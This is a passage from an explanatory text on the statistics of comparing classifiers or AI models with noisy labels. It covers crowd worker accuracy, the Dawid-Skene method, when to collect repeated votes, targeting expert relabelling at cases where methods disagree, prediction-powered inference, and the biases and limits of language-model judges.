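So far every annotator has had the same accuracy. In a real crowd, some workers are careful and others click at random to collect the fee. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) define a crowd's collective quality as the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is now a worker's accuracy. It is 1 if every worker is always right and 0 if every worker guesses at random. It would also be 1 if every worker were always wrong, so they assume that workers are right more than half the time on average.

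In the simplest example, each worker is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who answers at random. A crowd with 60% hammers has a quality of 0.6. Its average accuracy is 80%, so each vote is worth only 0.36 to a tester who can't tell the workers apart. A tester who knows who the spammers are can throw out their votes, which raises the average worth of a vote to 0.6. To tell A from B, the first tester needs 10,900 votes and the second needs about 6,500.

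In general, crowd quality is the most a single vote can be worth on average when the tester knows each worker's accuracy. The tester reaches this maximum by multiplying the score on each case by 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy of the worker who labelled it. The gain over treating all workers alike equals the variance of 2p − 1 across the crowd, so it is small if workers are similarly accurate. If their accuracies are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, knowing them raises the worth of a vote from 0.36 to only 0.37.

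Karger and colleagues studied how to label every case accurately, not how to compare methods. They show that the number of votes needed per case to reduce the share of wrong labels to f grows in proportion to log(1/f) divided by the crowd's quality. Halving the quality therefore doubles the votes needed, and so does going from 10% wrong labels to 1%. Their algorithm weights workers by how well their answers agree with other workers' answers, and it comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of votes. Choosing each new worker's questions based on earlier answers can improve on this by at most a constant factor, because the model assumes that workers leave after one batch and the tester can't call back the best ones. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) extends the model to cases that differ in difficulty.

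Workers' accuracy can be measured from how often they agree with one another, without knowing the right answers. Suppose three workers label the same cells and make independent mistakes, each with the same accuracy p on infected and healthy cells, though p may differ between workers. If two workers agree on a share a of the cells, then 2a − 1 equals the product of their values of 2p − 1. If the first and second workers agree on 74% of cells, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first worker, (2p − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p is 90%. The other two workers have accuracies of 80% and 70%.

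Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that works for any number of workers and answers. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient. Each worker has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each vote for each true answer. For the blood cells, the method works as follows:

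1. Estimate the probability that each cell is infected by the share of its votes that say so.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and use them to estimate the overall share of infected cells and each worker's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability for each cell. Multiply the overall share of infected cells by the probability that each worker would vote as they did if the cell were infected. Do the same for healthy, and divide each result by the sum of the two.
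4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of step 3 in which the majority is probably wrong. In terms of cells, suppose 20% are infected and two workers vote "infected" while a third votes "healthy". The first worker votes "infected" for 75% of infected cells but also for 40% of healthy ones, and the second for 65% and 30%. The third votes "healthy" for only 10% of infected cells and for 80% of healthy ones. The products are

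infected: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

healthy: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that the cell is infected is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. Here, one reliable vote against the rarer answer outweighs two fairly unreliable votes for it.

The method gives no weight to a worker who votes "infected" 90% of the time whatever the cell looks like, but votes from a worker with a strong, consistent bias can still be very informative. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdsourced votes per case. They got confident labels for most cases, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach.

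However, Dawid and Skene's method needs several workers to label the same cases, while under Dorner and Hardt's theorem one vote per case is best. A tester can combine the two by having every worker label a small shared set and collecting single votes for everything else. Ten shared cells are enough to catch nearly all workers who guess at random, since a coin toss gets all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. If each worker labels 200 cells, the ten shared ones take up 5% of the votes. Measuring finer differences between workers takes more shared cells. With 100 whose right answers are known, a worker's accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several votes on a small sample at the start, though their purpose is to find unclear instructions and ambiguous cases.

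Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that workers err independently for a given true answer. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a set of news texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. The method counts such agreement as evidence that the annotators are accurate, so it will rate a careful worker who finds the names as unreliable.

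### Repeated votes for training data

Researchers first studied repeated votes mainly for training data, where the evidence is mixed. As Dorner and Hardt report, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that, for certain decision-tree learners, many votes on each training case beat single votes on more cases when the votes were very noisy. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found that single votes on more cases worked better for adapting modern language models to a task when the noise was realistic. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found that the benefit of repeated votes depends on the task and the learning algorithm's settings.

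Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, encountered this trade-off when training a program to compare the strength of poker hands. The stronger hand can still lose, depending on cards not yet dealt, so the result of one deal is a noisy label. Dealing the remaining cards again gives another vote on the same pair of hands. Bertram and colleagues then studied the trade-off by adding controlled amounts of label noise to the MNIST handwritten digits. As the noise increased, repeated labels for old examples became more important than new examples.

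Learning theory alone would not predict this. Angluin and Laird's bound on their learner's error is lower with single votes on more cases, for the same reason that single votes are better for comparing two methods. The Laya study's results also favor single votes. When 20% of its 2,818 training labels were wrong, they were as useful as about 1,100 clean ones. With three votes per case, the same number of votes would label only 939 cases, worth at most 939 clean labels.

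Repeated votes can help when a learner behaves differently from the one in the theory. Some learners fit individual wrong labels, as the worst spam filter in Cormack and Kołcz's experiment probably did, and cleaner labels prevent this damage. More training cases may also bring little benefit once a learner has enough. If its accuracy is nearly the same with 3,000 clean cases as with 9,000, the tester loses almost nothing by labelling 3,000 cases three times each instead of 9,000 once. Adding cases to a test set, however, keeps reducing the random error in the measured gap, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

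### Cases without a single right answer

Whether a comment is offensive is partly a matter of opinion. Dorner and Hardt treat the crowd's majority view as the right answer and count disagreement with it as error. Other researchers want to know how well a model predicts the way opinions are split. A comment that 55% of people find offensive has the same majority label as one that 95% find offensive, but a good model should treat them differently.

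With this goal, single votes can make the worse model score better. Suppose 70% of people would call each comment in a test set offensive. Model A predicts 70% every time and Model B predicts 100%, so their true errors are 0 and 30 points. If the tester collects one vote per comment and measures the distance between the prediction and the vote, A is off by 30 points when the vote is "offensive" and by 70 points when it isn't, an average of 42. B is off by 0 or 100 points, an average of 30. B therefore scores better, and adding comments makes this result more certain. With 25 votes per comment, A's average measured error falls to about 7 points while B's stays at 30.

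In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied the trade-off with simulations based on seven real datasets, mostly about offensive or hateful language. They simulated human ratings for each case and drew Model A's ratings from the same distribution, making it an ideal model. For Model B, they moved each case's average rating up or down by a random amount. Each case received the same number of ratings from the human raters and from each model. Homan and colleagues then looked for the smallest total number of human ratings at which the average p-value fell below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the models were equally good. By the normal approximation, this criterion corresponds to about 64% power in a two-sided test, and 80% power would take nearly 50% more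 ratings.

In one setup, Homan and colleagues moved Model B's ratings by up to 0.1 and scored each model by the average distance between its mean rating and the human mean. The number of ratings needed then ranged from 2,000 for a set of toxic comments to 100,000 for tweets about Brexit. The best results came from 100 ratings per case on six of the seven datasets and from 10 on the seventh. Homan and colleagues conclude that a tester needs at least 25 raters per case for this kind of score, even with 1,000 cases.

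They also scored the models by counting the cases on which each was closer to the human mean. They expected extra cases to help this score more than extra ratings would, because a small change in a rating often leaves the winner of a case unchanged. Their tables only partly support this. When the two models were further apart, the best number of ratings per case was lower for this score on most datasets, but at the smaller difference of 0.1 it was still 100 on six datasets.

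Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations in *Forest vs Tree* for ratings that fall into categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They compared the models by accuracy and by total variation. Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and people's shares of each answer. The table gives the smallest number of human ratings that separated an ideal model from one with 30% noise, and the number of raters per case that gave the lowest p-value with that many ratings.

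| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per case | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, 2 answers | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety, 3 answers | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 2 answers | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

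For accuracy with few possible answers, these results agree with Dorner and Hardt's. But in simulations with artificial data in which one answer was more common than the others, the best number of raters for accuracy rose from 1 with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. When opinion is split among twelve answers, a single vote often misses the most common one. These simulations don't directly answer Dorner and Hardt's open question about tasks with more possible answers, though, because the models also gave more responses per case as the number of raters rose, which made their own results less random.

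Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that testers should use more cases to compare models with the majority view, and more raters per case to compare them with the range of opinions. The general advice is sound, but the numbers in the table are too extreme to copy. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per case covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 raters per case cover a single tweet. So few cases are enough in the simulations because the worse model has noise in its answers to every case. Real models are often equally good on most cases and differ sharply on a few, and a tester who uses eight comments would probably miss those few. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their results on newly collected ratings.

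The need for many raters also depends on how the tester measures error. In the example with 70% and 100%, squaring the distance between the prediction and each single vote gives A an average of 0.21 and B an average of 0.30, so the better model has the lower error. The randomness in a single vote adds the same amount to both models' average squared errors, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. With this score, a tester can compare predictions of how raters' opinions vary using one vote per case, and should do so if cases are free. None of the three simulation studies tried this approach.

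The third study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), accounts for the same person usually rating many cases. The earlier simulations treated every rating as independent, but someone who is easily offended will give high ratings to many cases. This study resampled real ratings with the raters' identities attached. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these groups together, the number of ratings needed to separate two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

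The best number of raters for accuracy was still one per case for the toxic comments, but it rose to 40 for the chatbot conversations and 100 for the offensive texts. Part of the reason may be how the simulation assigned raters. In one version for the chatbot data, the same raters judged every conversation, so "one rater per case" meant that one person's opinions decided the whole test. But the best number was also 40 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, so this can't be the full explanation. Dorner and Hardt's theorem assumes a newly drawn annotator for every vote, so a tester who applies it should spread the single votes over many people, because adding cases can't average out one person's opinions.

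## Using a limited number of expert labels

An expert's label is usually more accurate than one from a crowd worker or a language model, but it costs much more. A tester who can afford only a few hundred expert labels has to decide which cases to send to the expert and how to use the noisy labels on the rest.

### Why rescaling does not restore power

We can use expert labels to estimate the label error rate ε, then divide the measured gap by 1 − 2ε. As before, this corrects the size of the gap but enlarges its standard error by the same factor. With 10% wrong labels on 3,900 cells, the gap between A and B is 2.2 standard errors from zero both before and after the division, so the power stays at 61%.

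The estimate of ε is also rough. If an expert checks 200 random cells and finds 20 wrong labels, the 95% interval for ε runs from about 6% to 14%. More seriously, A and B disagree on only about 10 of those 200 cells, far too few to estimate ε_D. If the technician makes more errors on cells where A and B disagree, dividing by 1 − 2ε corrects too little. If those errors have reversed the order of the methods, the division increases the worse method's apparent lead.

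### Relabelling the disagreements

Only the cases where A and B disagree affect the gap between them, so the expert can skip the rest. If A and B disagree on 500 of 10,000 cells, an expert who labels those 500 gets the same gap as one who labels all 10,000. This removes all label error from the comparison, however many errors the technician made and whichever classifier they favoured, because the comparison no longer uses the technician's labels.

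With 500 expert labels on the disagreements, the tester has about a 99% chance of detecting B's 1-point lead. If the expert instead labelled 500 cells at random and the tester ignored the rest, the chance would be about 17%, because only about 25 of those cells would be disagreements.

The number of expert labels needed is the result of the paired formula multiplied by the disagreement rate d. The table shows this number for a true gap of 1 point and 80% power.

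| Disagreement rate | Expert labels if the expert labels every case | Expert labels if the expert labels only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 200 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 780 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,100 |

The saving is a factor of 1/d, so it is largest for methods that rarely disagree. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) studied this for developers checking whether a new version of a classifier is worse than the old one, and proved that no procedure can reliably settle this with fewer labels, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. In experiments on 785 pairs of old and new classifiers, updates that needed any expert labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the expert labelled every sampled case.

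Some updates need no expert labels. If two versions disagree on 0.3% of cases, the new one can't be more than 0.3 percentage points worse. A developer who would accept a loss of 0.5 points can therefore release the new version after confirming the low disagreement rate on enough unlabelled cases. This check was enough to approve 56% of the harmless updates in Balachandran's experiments.

Expert labels arrive one at a time, so a tester may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every label would produce false positives much more than 5% of the time. Balachandran uses wider confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. These intervals missed the true gap in only 0.02% of runs, although 5% was allowed, so a less strict method might need fewer labels.

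Relabelling a few items can settle a comparison when the methods differ a lot. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two automatic judges, JEV and GPT-6, on JudgeBench, a test of how well judges choose between answers. The two disagreed on 69 items. A human annotator sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and was undecided on the other 11. McNemar's statistic for 57 against 1 is 54, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

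### Conditions for a fair check

The expert should not know which method gave which answer, and ideally should label the case without seeing either answer. Including some undisputed cases keeps the expert from assuming that every case is controversial. *JEV-as-a-Judge* includes such control items, which also show how often the annotator disagrees with labels that neither judge disputed.

The methods being compared should have no vote on the final label. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people relabelled up to 100 cases per dataset on which the original label and two language models did not all agree. The two people first worked separately, then discussed their differences while looking at the models' answers. If they still disagreed, the final label was the most common of five: the original, one from each model and one from each person. On a yes-or-no question,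 if the two models agree and the two people don't, one person must have given the models' answer. That answer then has at least three of the five votes, so it becomes the final label whatever the original label was.

Checking only one method's failures biases the comparison in that method's favor. Suppose two equally accurate classifiers, A and B, disagree on 500 cases. Each is right on 250, and 10% of the labels in each group of 250 are wrong, so each still appears to win 250. B's developer asks an expert to review the 250 cases that B appears to have lost, and the expert finds 25 on which B was right. After these corrections B leads by 275 to 225, which is significant on McNemar's test. Reviewing A's apparent losses as well would have moved 25 cases back to A and restored the tie. An auditor who starts from one model's failures, as OpenAI did with o3, runs this risk if the repaired benchmark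 is then used to compare that model with others.

If there are too many disagreements to check, a tester can check a random sample. The tester may also check a larger share of the suspicious cases, provided the choice doesn't depend on the right answer and each case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if the expert checks every suspicious disagreement and a random fifth of the rest, each case checked from the rest counts five times. Balachandran warns against adding cases in response to user complaints, since users complain mostly when the answer was wrong.

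Each added method increases the number of cases the expert must check. If three methods answer yes-or-no questions and each pair disagrees on 5% of them, the expert must label 7.5% of the cases. With ten methods that depart independently from a shared majority answer, and the same 5% disagreement between pairs, the share rises to about 23%, or 2,300 of 10,000 cells. A method added later needs its own check, because it may disagree with the earlier methods on cases where they all agreed and the expert didn't review the label.

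Experts make mistakes too, probably more often on cases where the two methods disagree than on others. If the expert mislabels 10% of these disagreements at random, the noise multiplier is 1.56, the same as for any other labeller with that error rate. In some tasks the best available expert is the person who produced the data. Cormack and Kołcz suggest asking the original recipients of emails to spend an hour or two reviewing the messages on which spam filters disagree, which avoids showing private mail to strangers.

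With more than two possible answers, the methods may give different wrong answers. The expert still has to check these cases, although they don't affect the gap. If the output is an essay or a program, the methods almost never produce identical text, so the tester can't skip any case. Balachandran leaves such tasks out of the theory. Checking only the cases where an automatic grader gave the two methods different marks isn't safe, because the grader may have passed both programs when only one works.

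### Adding expert corrections to noisy labels

When matching the answers isn't possible, or when the tester also wants to know each method's accuracy, the expert can label a random sample of cases. The tester then uses these labels to correct the result from the noisy labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method of this kind, in which machine-learning predictions usually serve as the noisy labels.

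Take the earlier example in which technicians overlook young parasites, so that A appears to lead by 0.6 points although B is 1 point better. Suppose the technicians have labelled 200,000 cells and an expert relabels a random 2,000 of them. In a typical sample of that size:

- The expert finds that B alone is right on 60 cells and A alone on 40, so B leads by 1.0 point.
- By the technicians' labels, B wins 44 of these cells and A wins 56, so A leads by 0.6 points.
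- The correction is the difference between the two results, 1.6 points in B's favour.

Adding this correction to the technicians' result on all 200,000 cells gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 point, the true gap. Another random sample would give a slightly different correction, but the average correction over many samples is right whatever errors the technicians make.

In this example the standard error falls only from 0.50 points with the expert labels alone to 0.45. The tester can do better by giving the noisy labels a weight w:

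gap = expert gap on the sample + w × (noisy gap on all cases − noisy gap on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the plain method, and setting w = 0 ignores the noisy labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the noisy labels are biased. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to 0.40. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the weight from the data and finds that the result is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone. The plain method can be worse, and in a two-answer task it increases the random error when more than 25% of the noisy labels on disagreement cases are wrong.

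The possible saving depends on the correlation between the noisy and clean scores on each case. Suppose that label errors are equally likely whichever method is right, that the gap is small and that the task has two possible answers. Both scores are then zero unless the methods disagree, so each has a variance of about d. When they disagree, the product of the scores is +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong, so it averages d(1 − 2ε_D) over all cases. Dividing by d gives a correlation of 1 − 2ε_D.

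Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with unlimited noisy labels and the best weight, the number of expert labels needed falls to a share 1 − (correlation)² of the usual number. Substituting 1 − 2ε_D gives a saving of at most

1 / (1 − (1 − 2ε_D)²) = 1 / (4ε_D(1 − ε_D))

The next table shows what this means for A and B. In the last column, which combines both ideas, the expert labels a random sample of the disagreements and the tester uses the noisy labels for the rest.

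| Wrong labels among disagreements (ε_D) | Largest saving | Expert labels on random cells | Expert labels on random disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels not used | 1 | 3,900 | 190 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2,900 | 140 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1,400 | 70 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 750 | 37 |

Choosing the right cases for the expert to label saves many more expert labels here than using the noisy labels does. The savings from noisy labels also shrink when the supply of them is limited. If the tester has only 10,000 cells in all and ε_D is 10%, the expert must label about 1,900 random cells instead of 1,400.

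These numbers may look poor next to the earlier result, that 6,100 cells with 10% random errors are enough without any expert, because that result assumes the errors are equally common on both methods' wins. A tester who knows this to be true gains little from hiring an expert to compare the methods. The expert labels protect against errors that favour one method, and most of their cost comes from measuring that bias, even if it turns out to be zero.

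### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to mark other models' answers as right or wrong, or to choose the better of two. A judge can label very many cases cheaply, so random error matters less than whether its mistakes favour one model.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a fairly accurate judge can still get a ranking completely wrong. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every model answers correctly wherever the judge does. The models can then differ only on questions the judge got wrong. Each correct answer to one of those questions differs from the key and loses the model a point, so the best model comes last.

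To illustrate this, one experiment created a series of steadily better imaginary models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to MMLU. Scoring these models against GPT-4's answers, which are 84% accurate, badly distorted their ranking. The effect was milder but still strong when Llama 3 70B judged ten real models from the top of a leaderboard.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it marks 85% of each model's answers correctly, its errors could raise one model's score by 15 points and lower the other's by 15, so the agreement rate alone guarantees the right order only for gaps above 30 points. For a 2-point gap, the judge would have to be right on more than 99% of each model's answers. This is the worst case, since a judge's errors rarely all favor the same model, but the tester can't determine from the agreement rate how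 close the judge is to it.

### The factor-of-two bound

Prediction-powered inference can remove a judge's bias, but there is a limit to how many expert labels the judge can save. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's marks for one model's answers. They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many answers it marks.

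Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge also gets 900 marks right. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and makes its 100 mistakes by rejecting right ones. All 800 answers it accepts are then right, and half of the 200 it rejects are right. Without the judge, the variance of a single expert mark is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the rejected fifth of the answers remain uncertain, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the remaining variance is 0.25/5 = 0.05. The saving in expert labels is therefore a factor of 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. If the model and judge both have accuracy b, the same calculation gives 2b, which approaches two as b approaches one.

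The bound depends on the judge being no better at marking than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of four. Checking may be much easier than answering, for instance if the judge can run a program or compare an answer with a reliable key. The bound also assumes that the cases the expert labels are chosen at random. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing the cases into groups and correcting each group separately, but this rarely saved more than a factor of two when the judge was no stronger than the model.

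The experiments support the bound for models of similar strength. On MMLU, when leading models of the time judged one another, they reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often much less. The only exception was when they judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot replies, the factor stayed below two for all six models. The saving rose when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

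This bound applies to measuring one model's score and doesn't carry over directly to a comparison. For a paired comparison in a two-answer task, a judge cuts the number of expert labels needed by more than half whenever fewer than about 15% of its labels on disagreement cases are wrong. Suppose two methods are each 95% accurate, and a judge that is 90% accurate supplies one shared label per question, with independent errors. Using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of only 1.3 when measuring either method's accuracy, but by a factor of 2.8 when measuring the gap between them. The reduction is probably smaller with real judges, because they tend to err on the same questions as the models they judge, which raises ε_D.

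### Rescaling or correcting a judge's scores

Researchers disagree about how to use the expert labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend rescaling. The expert labels give two rates, the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The corrected accuracy is

(share the judge accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts) / J

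where J is again the Youden index. Their example is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Its raw scores are too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered estimates have a smaller variance than rescaled ones in large samples. Suppose the judge in the example marks a very large number of answers from a model that is right half the time. To match the precision of 100 expert labels used alone, the tester needs about 63 expert labels with the weighted prediction-powered method but 167 with rescaling, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

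Rescaling lets the tester reuse the judge's two rates for other models. Suppose the tester measures the rates on the model with 50% accuracy, which the judge scores at 60%, and then evaluates a model with 90% accuracy, which the judge scores at 84%. Rescaling gives the correct accuracy, (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90%, while subtracting the first model's 10-point bias gives 74%. The prediction-powered method therefore needs new expert labels for each model, while rescaling needs only one set if the judge's rates are the same for all of them.

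Those rates can differ greatly between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gave the true gap. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge. The third row uses one model's error rates for both models, and the fourth uses separate rates for each and twice as many expert labels.

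| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rescaled with shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rescaled with separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered with weighting | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling with shared rates made an already misleading result much worse, and nothing in its interval indicated the error. Only the prediction-powered method identified the correct winner, but its estimate was three times the true lead, which lies just outside its interval. Because J was so low for Gemma, this method relied mostly on the expert labels for that model,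 so an unrepresentative expert sample may explain the overestimate.

Fiedler recommends that testers report J separately for each model, with a confidence interval. If the two models' J values differ greatly, that is a good reason not to use shared rates, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics the difference was not significant, yet rescaling with shared rates still wrongly showed Qwen ahead. Measuring J separately also requires expert labels for each model, which removes much of the saving in labels that made rescaling attractive.

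Two other papers make rescaling more cautious. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) raises the significance threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and can let them vary by kind of output. Neither adjustment removes the bias if the judge's rates differ between two models on the same kind of output and the tester assumes they are equal.

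### Judges that favour similar models

A judge may favor models that share some of its mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar two models' answers are after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. But the link remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. Similarity mattered more for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, while the scores that more capable judges gave depended more on accuracy.

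Similarity doesn't explain every bias. When Fiedler repeated the biology comparison with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it put Gemma 3, a model from its own family, 11.5 points behind Qwen, almost as far behind as Mistral Large did. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge from an unrelated company is neutral, or use a judge's family alone to predict which model it will favour.

As with human annotators, a majority vote of several judges can't correct a mistake they all share. Expert labels on a sample of cases can reveal such a mistake, and the sample doesn't have to be a simple random one. For open-ended answers, the expert could check every case on which the judge gave the two models different marks, plus one in ten of the rest, with each of the latter given a weight of ten. This focuses the expert's work where a difference is most likely, but still finds some of the cases on which the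 judge wrongly gave both models the same mark.

Platforms that rank chatbots through head-to-head votes often use earlier results to choose the next pair, so that they can collect more votes on close contests. Most prediction-powered methods, however, assume that the tester chose the cases without looking at earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends these methods to such rankings, with confidence intervals that remain valid even if the statistical model of people's preferences is wrong.
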